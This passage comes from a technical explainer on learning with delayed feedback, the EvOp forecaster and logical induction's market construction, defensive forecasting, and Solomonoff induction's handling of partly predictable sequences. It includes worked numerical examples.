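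A better algorithm can't fix this in general. In *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026) obtain regret of order $\sqrt{D} + \sqrt{T}$ for convex losses, where $D$ is the sum of all the delays. This matches the known lower bound. If the answer to question $t$ arrives at around round $2t$, then $D$ grows in proportion to $T^2$. The regret bound therefore grows in proportion to $T$, so the regret per round need not shrink.

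A few very late answers do little harm, because the learner can ignore them. Ten answers that are each 5,000 rounds late would add about 224 to the bound (up to a constant factor), but skipping those rounds adds only about 10. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022) proves that bounds with this kind of skipping can't be improved without further assumptions. The proof divides the rounds into blocks and gives every round in a block the same losses, so each block is equivalent to a single round with much larger losses.

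### One coin, predicted a million times

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) use a similar construction in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* to show that even a perfect forecaster can have high regret. The learner predicts a fair coin toss once before seeing the result, then a second toss 10 times before seeing its result, then a third 100 times, and so on. The loss is squared error.

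The best possible forecast is always 1/2, which loses 1/4 per prediction. We compare it with two "gamblers", one always certain of heads and the other always certain of tails. After six coins there have been 111,111 predictions, of which 100,000 were about the sixth coin. If that coin landed heads, the first gambler lost nothing on it and at most 11,111 on the earlier coins. The forecaster that always gives 1/2 lost about 27,778 in total, so its regret against the first gambler is at least 16,667, or 15% of the number of predictions. If the coin landed tails, the same bound holds for its regret against the second gambler.

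No forecaster has any information about the current coin, so every forecaster's expected loss is at least 1/4 per prediction. But after each coin, one of the gamblers has an average loss below 1/10. The expected regret per prediction at these points is therefore always above 0.15, so it doesn't converge to zero.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about exponential weights. If the learner saw each answer immediately, it would know the sixth coin after one prediction and get the other 99,999 right. With the delay, predicting the coin 100,000 times is like placing one large bet. Winning that bet isn't evidence of skill, and the next coin counts ten times as much.

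The same thing can happen with deterministic questions: a hundred thousand of them might all depend on the same distant digit of π. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor give the example of a chaotic component that appears many times in a large physics simulation.

Giving later predictions less weight solves the problem in some environments but not others. If the loss on prediction $n$ is weighted by $1/n$, every coin has roughly equal influence and the gamblers lose their advantage, but this fails if the learner has to predict the $k$-th coin $10^{10^k}$ times. One could choose a new weighting for each environment, but Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor object that this is close to building in the right forecaster from the start.

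### Waiting for the answer before the next test

To solve this, they compare forecasters only on *independent* subsequences of predictions, in which the answer to each prediction arrives before the next one is made. On the coins, such a subsequence contains at most one prediction per coin. A gambler then loses 1/2 per test on average and the perfect forecaster loses 1/4, and no single coin can outweigh the results of many earlier ones.

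The algorithm, called EvOp for "eventually optimal", compares every pair of forecasters $i$ and $j$ in this way. It finds the first question on which their forecasts differ by more than $1/m$, waits for the answer, then looks for the next such question, and so on. For squared error, the score of $i$ against $j$ is

$$\sum_{k} \left( \ell_i(k) - \ell_j(k) - \frac{\varepsilon}{m^2} \right),$$

where $k$ runs over the tests, $\ell_i(k)$ is the loss of $i$ on test $k$, and $\varepsilon$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Lower scores are better. EvOp does this for every rival $j$ and every whole number $m$, takes the worst result for each forecaster, and copies the forecaster whose worst result is lowest. (It also adds $i - j - m$ to each score, so that only finitely many comparisons matter at any time.)

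The term $\varepsilon/m^2$ is an allowance in favour of the forecaster under test. A rival must show a larger advantage the longer the comparison runs, so a rival's lucky streak is unlikely to overtake a good forecaster late on. The allowance is too small to offset a bad forecaster's errors. With $\varepsilon = 1/2$ and $m = 3$, it is about 0.06 per test, while a gambler falls behind the perfect forecaster by 0.25 per test on average. The gambler's score therefore rises by about 0.19 per test and grows without limit.

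Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor prove that if some forecaster in the list makes the best possible predictions on a subsequence, EvOp's predictions on that subsequence converge to that forecaster's with probability 1. The optimal forecaster's worst score stays bounded, because on independent tests other forecasters can do better only by chance. Any forecaster that keeps differing from it by some fixed amount has a score that goes to infinity. So EvOp eventually chooses only among finitely many forecasters, all of which agree with the optimal one in the limit.

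Forecasters may decline to predict, and the theorem only covers an optimal forecaster if every question it predicts on eventually gets an answer. Otherwise, comparing forecasters could mean waiting forever for an answer.

Convergence can be extremely slow, and Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor write that calling their bounds weak "is an understatement". If the answer to question $n$ arrives at round $2^n$, the first four answers used in a comparison that starts at round 1 arrive at rounds 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the fifth arrives at a round whose number has almost 20,000 digits.

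EvOp's guarantee also differs in kind from a regret bound. Exponential weights does nearly as well as the best expert, even if all the experts are mediocre. EvOp has a guarantee only when one of the forecasters is optimal, and Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor left open how to match the best of several imperfect ones. That seems a serious drawback for a learner with limited computing time, because the forecasters it is compared with will usually all be imperfect.

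The theorem also assumes that the answers are random, whereas the digits of π are fixed. Applying the theorem to those digits would require a definition of what it means for a fixed sequence to look random to every forecaster with limited time, and Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor had no satisfactory definition. *Logical Induction*, published later the same year, does cover fixed mathematical facts. In one of its theorems, Garrabrant and colleagues again use subsequences in which each answer arrives before the next prediction, and they show that a logical inductor's probabilities are neither too high nor too low on average.

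EvOp also treats every question separately. It might give probability 0.7 to "this program outputs 1" and 0.7 to "this program does not output 1", and the algorithm would not correct this before the answer arrived.

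## What is a logical inductor, and how is one computed?

A logical inductor's probabilities are prices at which traders may buy or sell shares in sentences. A share is worth \$1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Prices link the answers to related questions, which EvOp treats separately. If a sentence and its negation both cost 70 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for \$1.40 and will owe only \$1. A logical inductor may still set inconsistent prices like these on some days, but no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profit from them.

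### Prices and plausible worlds

Garrabrant and colleagues work with a formal language whose sentences can describe numbers and the behaviour of programs. For example, a sentence can state that another program will cooperate in a game (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*). A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day, and $P_n(\varphi)$ is the price of the sentence φ on day $n$.

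The learner gets its information from a deductive process, a computable procedure that releases a growing finite list of proved sentences. $D_n$ is the list on day $n$. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

To value a share in a sentence that hasn't been settled, we need to know which combinations of truth values are still possible. A *world* labels every sentence true or false. Garrabrant and colleagues count a world as plausible on day $n$ if it makes everything in $D_n$ true and is propositionally consistent, meaning it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". For instance, "A and B" must be true exactly when A and B are both true.

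A plausible world can be mathematically impossible. The 87,653rd digit of π can be both a 7 and a 3 in such a world until the deductive process releases sentences that rule this out. Plausibility in this sense is close to Hacking's idea of what is possible as far as a person knows, but it is stricter about simple inferences. If $D_n$ contains A and "A implies B", then B is true in every plausible world on day $n$, even if the deductive process hasn't released it. So some logical omniscience remains, and achieving it takes computation. Thirty unrelated sentences have over a billion combinations of truth values, and the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues may have to check them all.

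### Traders

Each day, a trader writes a formula for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day's. The formula can combine prices and rational numbers using addition, multiplication, the maximum of two numbers, and division by numbers that are at least 1. An efficiently computable trader must write its formula in polynomial time, but it doesn't need the day's prices to do so, because they are inputs to the formula.

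One simple trader compares the prices of φ and "not not φ". It buys shares of the cheaper one and sells the same number of shares of the more expensive one, where that number equals the price difference in dollars. If φ is priced at 30 cents and "not not φ" at 50 cents, it buys 0.2 shares of φ and sells 0.2 shares of "not not φ". This brings in 4 cents, and the two holdings cancel out because the sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world.

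Let $T_i[\varphi]$ be the number of shares of φ that the trader buys on day $i$, with sales counted as negative. If $W(\varphi)$ is 1 when φ is true in the world $W$ and 0 when it is false, then the trader's total gain in $W$ after day $n$ is

$$V_n(W) = \sum_{i \le n} \sum_{\varphi} T_i[\varphi]\,\big(W(\varphi) - P_i(\varphi)\big).$$

### Exploitation

A trader *exploits* the market if the values $V_n(W)$, taken over all days $n$ and all worlds $W$ that are plausible on day $n$, have a lower limit but no upper limit. **A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.**

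Suppose the price of "1+1=2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the deductive process releases the sentence on day 10, the trader's lowest plausible value is −\$4.50, which it reaches on day 9. On day 10 its holdings are worth a net \$5 in every plausible world. Their net value rises by another 50 cents every day after that, so this trader exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost \$5. Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", at least one of φ and ψ is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least \$10. A trader that can keep buying at these prices exploits the market.

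The gain may exist in only some of the plausible worlds. If the price of an undecidable sentence falls towards zero, a trader can buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, and so on. It spends at most \$1 in total, but its shares grow in value without limit in the worlds where the sentence is true. This counts as exploitation even though the trader never collects any money.

A trader can profit repeatedly without exploiting the market if the amount it risks has no limit. Suppose the price of a sentence keeps rising and falling. A trader might buy 10 shares when the price is low and sell them when it is high, then do the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000, and so on. It makes money each time, but it puts more and more at risk. If it never held more than one share, it would exploit the market.

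In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) calls the criterion a weak "no Dutch book" condition. It is weaker than de Finetti's because it considers only efficiently computable strategies and allows any finite loss. A bookie who looks up one digit of π can still win a bet against a logical inductor, but no efficient method can keep winning such bets forever with limited risk.

### A sentence about its own price

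The operations allowed in a trader's formula ensure that the trader's orders change continuously with the prices. Without this restriction, no market could meet the criterion. Let χ be the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such self-referential sentences. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and a share is worth \$1. Otherwise, χ is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that buys one share when the price is below 50 cents and sells one when it is 50 cents or more therefore always gains at least 50 cents. By doing this every day with a new sentence of this kind, the trader would exploit every market.

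This is Putnam's diagonal construction in the form of a bet. A continuous trader can't carry it out, because it has to switch gradually from buying to selling. For example, it might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and change its order steadily in between. At 49.9 cents it buys a tenth of a share and gains about 5 cents. At exactly 50 cents it does nothing. However steep the switch is, there will always be a price at which the trader doesn't trade. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to seeing the prices with finite precision.

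A trader with enough time to compute the day's prices itself could get around the continuity restriction. It could use those prices to choose between "buy one share" and "sell one share", then submit its choice as a fixed instruction, which is continuous. A logical inductor's prices therefore can't be computable in polynomial time.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if each sentence $\chi_n$ states that its own price on day $n$ is below a fixed threshold $p$, strictly between 0 and 1, then the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ converges to $p$. If that price were below $p$ by some fixed margin on infinitely many days, a trader could buy true sentences on those days for less than $p$ each. If it were above $p$ by some fixed margin on infinitely many days, a trader could sell sentences that are all false. Either way, the trader can wait for the deductive process to settle one sentence before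 betting on the next, so it never risks more than \$1.

With a threshold of 80 cents, the price ends up so close to 80 cents that traders can't tell whether it is above or below. To any efficient trader, the price must look about 80% likely to be below the threshold, since otherwise the trader could profit by buying or selling.

Reflective oracles avoid a similar contradiction by answering at random. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues is deterministic, so each $\chi_n$ has a definite truth value that anyone can work out from that day's prices. With a threshold of 50 cents, the learner still has a log loss of about one bit a day on these sentences. It predicts them as badly as Putnam's argument would suggest, but no efficient trader can make unlimited gains from this.

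### Budgets and the trading firm

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm simulates a market containing every efficient trader and has three parts: a budgeter, a trading firm and a market maker.

The algorithm first needs a list of the efficient traders, which are those that run in polynomial time. No program can determine in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and stops each program after the number of steps its polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid formula by then, it makes no trade that day. Every pair therefore defines an efficient trader, and every efficient trader appears at least once.

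The budgeter takes a trader and a budget of $b$ dollars and ensures that the trader never loses more than $b$ dollars in any plausible world. In a world $W$, the trader has $b + V_{n-1}(W)$ dollars left at the start of day $n$. If the trader's order for the day would lose more than that in $W$, the budgeter scales the whole order down until the loss is affordable. It does this for every plausible world and uses the smallest resulting order.

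Suppose a trader with a budget of \$2 is down \$1.50 in some plausible world, and today's order would lose another \$1 there. Only 50 cents are left, so the budgeter halves the order. It also blocks all of the trader's orders from the next day on, because the trader's losses would have reached \$2.50 if the order had not been halved. The budgeter does not affect a trader whose losses always stay below its budget.

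The trading firm combines all the traders into one. It includes a copy of every trader with every whole-dollar budget, since nobody knows in advance how much a successful trader will have to risk. If $B_n^{k,b}$ is the order of trader $k$ with budget $b$ on day $n$, the firm's order is

$$F_n = \sum_{k \le n} \sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\, B_n^{k,b}.$$

Trader $k$ joins on day $k$, so the firm has only $n$ traders to consider on day $n$. There are infinitely many budgets, but all copies of a trader with budgets above a certain size place the same order, so the algorithm can add up their weights in one step.

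No copy can lose more than its budget, so the firm's total loss can't exceed

$$\sum_{k \ge 1} \sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2$$

dollars in any plausible world.

### The market maker

The market maker takes the firm's formula for the day and looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Suppose there is only one sentence to trade. If the firm would buy at some prices and sell at others, there is a price in between at which it does neither, because the formula is continuous. If it would buy at every price, the market maker sets the price at \$1, where the firm makes no profit even if the sentence is true. If it would sell at every price, the market maker sets the price at \$0.

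With many sentences, the firm's order for one can depend on the prices of all the others. The proof uses a rule for adjusting all the prices at once:

$$\text{fix}(P)(\varphi) = \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ P(\varphi) + F_n(P)[\varphi])\big).$$

Here $F_n(P)[\varphi]$ is the number of shares of φ that the firm would buy at prices $P$. The rule raises the price of anything the firm would buy and lowers the price of anything it would sell, but keeps every price between 0 and 1. (Adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense, but the proof only needs the price to move in the right direction.)

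If the firm trades in $m$ sentences, their prices form a point in an $m$-dimensional cube. The rule is continuous and keeps prices inside the cube, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one point unchanged. At that point, the firm buys only sentences priced at 1, because the rule would raise any lower price. Similarly, it sells only sentences priced at 0. Neither trade can make a profit, whether the sentences are true or false.

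Brouwer's theorem doesn't provide a way to find the fixed point, and the prices there may be irrational. The market maker therefore goes through all finite lists of rational prices and stops at the first one at which the firm would gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whichever sentences are true. Such a list exists because the firm's gain changes continuously with the prices, so rational prices close enough to the fixed point meet this bound. Each check takes finite time because the firm's gain depends only on the truth values of the sentences in its order. Sentences that the firm isn't trading get a price of 0.

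The market maker doesn't use the deductive process. It limits its losses in every world, including those that the proved sentences have ruled out. Proofs affect the prices through the budgeter, which ignores worlds that are no longer plausible, and through any traders whose programs search for proofs. *Market Logic I* describes a related design in which the market maker also predicts the day's orders and uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to set prices that leave it with no risk of loss.

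### One day by hand

Suppose the firm has only two traders and one sentence to trade. Trader one has weight 1/2 and buys $0.8 - p$ shares at price $p$, so it buys below 80 cents and sells above. Trader two has weight 1/4 and buys $0.4 - p$ shares. (These weights are simpler than those in the full algorithm.) The firm's order is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - p) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0.4 - p) = 0.5 - 0.75p,$$

which is zero at $p = 2/3$. This is the average of 0.8 and 0.4 when the first counts twice as much as the second.

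At this price, trader one buys 0.133 shares and trader two sells 0.267. After weighting, each trade comes to 0.067 shares, so they cancel.

| | Trader one (buys) | Trader two (sells) | Firm, after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence is true | Gains 4.4 cents | Loses 8.9 cents | 0 |
| The sentence is false | Loses 8.9 cents | Gains 17.8 cents | 0 |

If the deductive process proves the sentence, trader one gains at trader two's expense, and the firm as a whole breaks even.

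The market maker's search might not find exactly 2/3. On day 1 it accepts any prices at which the firm gains at most 50 cents, and even a price of 0 passes, since the firm would get half a share for free. By day 10 the limit is about a tenth of a cent, and the price must be between about 0.663 and 0.669.

Prices can also improve over time as traders who bet badly lose their money. Suppose a new sentence comes up every day, the deductive process proves it the next day, and both traders keep using the same formulas with budgets of \$1 each. If we ignore the small errors in the search, trader two loses 8.9 cents a day and has about 2 cents left after 11 days. On day 12 the budgeter cuts trader two's order, and the price rises to about 75 cents. From day 13 trader two is out of the market and the price is 80 cents.

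In the full firm this happens more gradually, because copies of trader two with budgets of \$2, \$3 and so on keep trading longer, each with half the weight of the one before. The firm also includes many other traders, some of which buy these sentences at any price below \$1. In the long run, these buyers push the price higher than trader one would.

### Why no efficient trader exploits the prices

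The proof combines a limit on what the firm can gain with a limit on what it can lose. The market maker lets the firm gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, so its total gain in any world is less than

$$\frac12 + \frac14 + \frac18 + \cdots = 1$$

dollar, however long the market runs.

Now suppose some efficient trader exploits the market. It appears on the list, say as trader $k$. The firm ignores its trades before day $k$, but there are only finitely many of these, so omitting them changes its total by a limited amount. Its losses are also limited, by the definition of exploitation. Some budget $b$ is therefore larger than any loss it ever faces, and the copy with that budget makes all of its trades in full. This copy's gains have no upper limit.

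Let $G$ be the copy's gain in some plausible world. The firm receives $2^{-k-b}\,G$ from this copy and loses at most \$2 on all the others, so its total gain is at least

$$2^{-k-b}\,G - 2.$$

If $G$ can be arbitrarily large, so can the firm's gain. But the firm always gains less than \$1, so no efficient trader exploits the market. The proof works for any deductive process because the market maker limits the firm's gain in every world.

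### How much can one trader win?

The same two limits give a cap on profits. Since $2^{-k-b}\,G - 2 < 1$, the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ can never gain as much as

$$3 \cdot 2^{k+b}$$

dollars in any plausible world. This is \$12 for the first trader on the list with a budget of \$1, and \$6,144 for the tenth with the same budget. If the tenth trader needs a budget of \$20, the cap is about \$3.2 billion.

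In the betting game on sequences, the rivals only pass money among themselves, so a rival with starting weight $w$ can at most end up with all of it, turning its dollar into $1/w$ dollars. In the firm, the copy has weight $w = 2^{-k-b}$ and its gain is capped at $3/w$, because the other copies can lose up to \$2 in total and the market maker can let the firm gain up to \$1.

The caps depend on the weights in similar ways, but the weights are very different. Solomonoff induction gives a 20-bit program a weight of about one in a million. If the list of traders is in order of program length, a trader with a 20-bit program may be about a million places down. Its weight is then around $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and its cap has some 300,000 digits. The construction could easily be changed to use weights based on program length, because the proof only needs every copy to have a positive weight and the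 firm's total possible loss to be finite. The criterion requires only that each trader's gains have some limit, however large.

### Defensive forecasting

Choosing a forecast by finding a price at which a bettor won't bet is an older idea than logical induction. *Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, describes a game in which a player called Skeptic bets against a forecaster's probabilities. Before each forecast, Skeptic announces how much it would bet at every possible probability, and this amount must vary continuously with the probability. The forecaster then chooses a probability at which Skeptic bets nothing. If there isn't one, the forecaster chooses 1 if Skeptic would always bet on the event and 0 if it would always bet against it. Skeptic's money can never increase, whatever happens. The market maker's method is the same when there is only one sentence to price.

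Vovk and colleagues also discuss a sequence devised by the statistician Philip Dawid, in which each bit is 1 exactly when the forecast for it is below 0.5. This sequence is the counterpart of the sentence about its own price. Vovk and colleagues' forecasts converge to 0.5 on it, and no continuous test can detect that each forecast is on the wrong side of 0.5.

The quality of the forecasts depends on the tests they have to pass. If Skeptic checks only whether the forecasts are right on average, the forecaster can pass by always answering 0 or 1, choosing each answer to correct the total error so far. The total error never exceeds 1, but the forecasts are useless. The forecaster has to do better when Skeptic also checks groups of similar forecasts, for instance whether events with a forecast near 0.3 happen about 30% of the time. In one simulation, this kind of test gave forecasts almost the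 same as Laplace's on 1,000 random bits. When 1,000 zeros followed, the forecasts fell fairly quickly. Logical induction takes the idea much further by using every efficient trader as a test.

Vovk's *Predictions as statements and decisions* traces defensive forecasting back to a 1976 result of Levin's. Levin proved that some forecasts pass a universal test of randomness whatever the data, but those forecasts aren't computable. Defensive forecasting gets computable forecasts by choosing computable tests. Perdomo and Recht's survey *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) describes the method's predictions as the result of correcting past mistakes.

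### Markets that learn

Garrabrant and colleagues also credit *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012), which showed that a betting market can be a learning algorithm. The traders in this market follow the Kelly rule, betting to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. The market price is then the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Each outcome changes the traders' wealth exactly as it changes the experts' weights in a mixture under logarithmic loss, so the market has the same regret bound as the mixture.

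With the two traders from the worked example, the price would rise faster in this market. If trader one starts with two thirds of the money, the first price is again 2/3. After one true sentence, trader one has 80% of the money and the price is 0.72. After another, trader one has 89% and the price is about 0.76. In the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, the traders' weights never change, so the price stays at about 2/3 until trader two has nearly run out of money.

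The Kelly market can update so quickly because every bet pays out before the next round begins, which means the traders always know how much money they have. In a market for mathematical sentences, a bet may stay open longer than anyone can wait, and a trader's wealth depends on which sentences turn out to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value each trader's holdings separately in every plausible world. Their traders don't have to follow the Kelly rule or have any beliefs. A program that only looks for sentences with inconsistent prices is a valid trader, and the market has to withstand its trades too.

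## What happens when only part of the data is predictable?

A trader in logical induction can bet on one kind of sentence and ignore all others, whereas a hypothesis in Solomonoff induction has to assign a probability to every bit, and its weight depends on how well it predicts all of them. This difference matters when a simple rule determines some of the data and nothing computable describes the rest.

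If a sequence's even bits are all 1 and its odd bits follow no computable rule, most people would soon expect a 1 in every even position. The convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that Solomonoff induction will do the same, because the theorem assumes a computable source. The regret bound still holds, but it doesn't guarantee this either. A predictor that is certain of the even bits and gives each odd bit probability 1/2 loses one bit per pair, and $M$'s total loss can exceed this predictor's only by a constant. But if $M$ predicts the odd bits slightly better than chance, it can lose what it gains there on the even bits forever without violating the bound.

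*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) points out that in ordinary classification, only part of the data need be predictable. For example, a learner sees an image of a character, guesses which character it is, and is then told the right answer. The rule that connects images to characters may be fairly simple, but the images needn't come from any computable distribution.

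### What the normalised version learns

Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised predictor $M'$ does learn such patterns. Suppose a program always halts and, after reading the data so far, either predicts the next bit or declines to. If it makes infinitely many predictions and all are right, then on the bits it predicts, the probability that $M'$ assigns to the correct value converges to 1.

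In the example, a program breaks the pattern when it first prints a 0 in an even position. That 0 marks a definite stopping point, so any such program can be turned into one that prints the same string and halts. The programs that print exactly a string $x$ and halt have a total weight of roughly $2^{-K(x)}$, and changing the last bit of $x$ changes this by at most a constant factor. The probability that $M'$ gives to a violation is therefore at most a constant times

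$$\frac{2^{-K(x)}}{M(x)},$$

where $x$ is the data up to and including the correct bit. This ratio tends to zero on every infinite sequence, because the programs that halt at exactly that point become a negligible share of all those that print $x$. For this last step, Lattimore and colleagues cited an unpublished result by four other mathematicians.

The theorem requires the program to halt even when it makes no prediction. It therefore doesn't cover a rule that predicts a 1 if program number $n$ halts and otherwise makes no prediction, because no program can determine in every case whether that rule makes a prediction. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem is false for rules of this kind.

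The unnormalised $M$ can fail on a pattern just as simple, in which each even bit repeats the odd bit before it. Lattimore and colleagues first fix a number $n$ and build a string one bit at a time. Whenever one continuation has a weight above $2^{-n}$, they take the other. Each step discards more than $2^{-n}$ of the limited total weight, so the process must end, and the two continuations of the final string have a total weight of at most $2^{1-n}$. The string itself has much more weight, because a program can build it from $n$ alone, and describing $n$ takes only about $2\log_2 n$ bits. For $n = 100$, ignoring constants, $M$ assigns a probability of at most about $2^{-86}$ to there being any next bit.

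Lattimore and colleagues join strings like this together and write every bit twice. On the resulting sequence, $M$'s probability for the correct bit at even positions never converges to 1. The shortfall is probability that $M$ assigns to neither bit, rather than to the wrong one, and normalising removes it.

### How quickly it learns

The 2011 theorem gives no rate of convergence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, supply one, with a proof that doesn't need the unpublished result. (They looked for a public version of that result and didn't find one.) Let $e_t$ be the probability that $M'$ gives to the wrong value of bit $t$. If a program of $k$ bits can check whether data fit the pattern, then

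$$\sum_t e_t^2 = O(k^4\,4^k),$$

where the sum covers only the bits that the pattern fixes. For $k = 100$, ignoring the constant, this is about $1.6 \times 10^{68}$. If a 100-bit program generated the entire sequence, the errors would add up to at most about 69, even without squaring. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether the exponential bound can be improved to a polynomial one.

The exponential factor comes from the method of proof. For each pattern, the new proof constructs a semimeasure that keeps enough weight on the sequences that obey the pattern. This semimeasure is one of the hypotheses in the universal mixture, with a weight of about $2^{-k}$. The proof of the convergence theorem takes logarithms, so a weight of $2^{-k}$ contributes only $k$ bits in total. The new proof instead compares the mixture with the semimeasure directly at each prediction, so the bound on every error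 contains a factor of $2^k$.

If the errors are not squared, their sum can be infinite. For the pattern of repeated bits, Bauwens and Kuznetsov construct a sequence on which the total error after $N$ bits is at least a constant times $\log N/\log\log N$ for infinitely many $N$. This rules out the bound Lattimore and colleagues had hoped for, which would have limited the total error using only the complexity of the pattern.

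Bauwens and Kuznetsov illustrate this with two people who watch the sun rise every day. One also gets an extra piece of information each day from an unexplained black box. Both grow ever more confident that the sun will rise the next day. The person without the box also comes to believe that the sun will always rise, but for some sequences of extra information, the person with the box expects that one day it won't. These sequences are very unusual, since they have probability zero under every computable distribution.

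The bound for online classification is much better. If a $k$-bit program computes the correct labels within some fixed computable time limit, the sum of squared errors on the labels is $O(k^3\log^4 k)$, whatever the inputs are. For $k = 100$ this is about two billion, ignoring a constant that depends on the time limit. The time limit applies only to the labelling rule, and $M'$ is still uncomputable.

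The proof uses the same idea as the learner that follows the majority of the experts that have never been wrong. There are fewer than $2^k$ candidate rules. A first group follows the majority label on every input, and the rules that disagree move to a second group, which has at most half as many rules. Repeating this gives $k$ groups, so no rule moves more than $k$ times. Listing the candidates requires a time limit, because otherwise some of them might run forever.

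A predictor that takes the input images as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels does even better. By the usual dominance argument, its errors for a $k$-bit rule add up to at most about $k \ln 2$ without squaring, or 69 for a 100-bit rule. Having to predict the images too makes the labels harder to learn. But using this predictor requires knowing in advance which bits to predict.

### A hypothesis that is right about the wrong bits

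The hard bits can interfere with the easy ones because a mixture adjusts its weights after every bit, hard or easy. *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* (cousin_it, 2018) proposed handling mathematics by telling $M$ which sentences have been proved or refuted. It assumed that $M$ picks up every computable regularity. When Vanessa Kosoy asked for a proof, cousin_it found a small counterexample for mixtures in general and withdrew the claim.

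The counterexample has two hypotheses with equal initial weight. The first assigns probability 1 to a 0 at each even bit and 1/2 at each odd bit, and the second reverses these probabilities. The data are all 0s. Each odd bit doubles the second hypothesis's weight relative to the first, and each even bit undoes this. Before every even bit, the first hypothesis therefore has weight 1/3 and the second 2/3, so the mixture's probability of a 0 there stays at 2/3 however much data it has seen.

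Garrabrant replied with a version that applies directly to Solomonoff induction. It uses the earlier sequence, whose even bits are all 1, and compares two hypotheses. The first is uncomputable and predicts every odd bit correctly. It also predicts the even bits correctly, except that it gives every fifth even bit only a 10% chance of being 1. The second gives every even bit a 100% chance of being 1 but gives each odd bit only a 50% chance.

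| Probability given to what happens in five pairs | Added hypothesis | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Five odd bits | 1 | 1/32 |
| First four even bits | 1 | 1 |
| Fifth even bit | 0.1 | 1 |
| All ten bits | 0.1 | 1/32, or about 0.031 |

The added hypothesis's weight relative to its rival's grows by a factor of 3.2 every five pairs. Even if it starts with a millionth of the rival's weight, it is ahead after 60 pairs. From then on, the mixture's forecast for every fifth even bit approaches a 10% chance of a 1, and the mixture repeats this error forever. The regret bound does not reveal the error because the mixture's total loss is still low. The mixture loses about 3.3 bits every five pairs, while the rival loses 5.

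The mixture would recover if it also contained a corrected copy of the added hypothesis, with the same forecasts for the odd bits and certainty about the even ones. The copy's weight relative to the original would grow by a factor of 10 every five pairs. Solomonoff's class contains many such copies, because a short patch is usually enough to change what a program predicts on even bits. Garrabrant therefore argued that if Solomonoff induction gets these problems right, it does so because of the closure properties of its class of hypotheses, not because of the way it combines them.

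The results for reflective oracles support this view. Kusum builds a comparison hypothesis by taking the universal predictor's own forecasts and replacing them with the pattern's wherever the pattern makes a prediction. With a reflective oracle, this hypothesis is always in the predictor's class. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can't guarantee this in general, because no program can approximate its forecasts from below. The hypothesis and the predictor differ only on the predictable bits, so dominance limits the predictor's total log loss on those bits to the length of the pattern's description plus a constant. For a 100-bit pattern, the limit is about 100 bits rather than $2^{100}$.

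The method also covers patterns that give only a probability, such as "each even-numbered bit is 1 with 70% probability", or only a range of probabilities. Lattimore and colleagues had left open whether their theorem extends to random patterns, and Kusum answers this only for the reflective version.

A hypothesis that copies the mixture's overall forecast on some bits keeps the same weight in the mixture over those bits, so in effect it is judged only on the others. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant recalls noticing in November 2015 that reflective oracles make this possible. The central idea of logical induction came three months later, when Garrabrant considered gamblers who can see the probabilities and bet only when they want to.

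### The trader who bets on every fifth even bit

A logical inductor can't keep making the error in the table. Garrabrant notes that the framework also applies to bit sequences. Suppose the learner sets prices for claims such as "bit 10 is 1" and sees each bit before the next trade. A trader can ignore the odd bits and buy $1-p$ shares in every fifth even bit being 1, where $p$ is the price. If the price is 10 cents, the trader pays 9 cents for 0.9 shares that turn out to be worth 90 cents, a gain of 81 cents each time.

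The trader never has more than 25 cents at risk, because $p(1-p)$ is at most 1/4 and each bet pays out before the next. Its total gain is

$$\sum_i (1-p_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the price at its $i$-th bet. If the price stayed near 10 cents, this sum would grow without limit and the trader would exploit the market. In a logical inductor, the sum must therefore be finite and the price must converge to \$1.

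The trader bets only on the even bits, so it loses nothing when another trader predicts the odd bits well. In the mixture, the rival hypothesis loses half its weight relative to the added hypothesis on every odd bit. According to Garrabrant, adding uncomputable traders to the market wouldn't bring the error back, because the market must still prevent the even-bit trader from exploiting it.

### Is this a complaint against Bayes?

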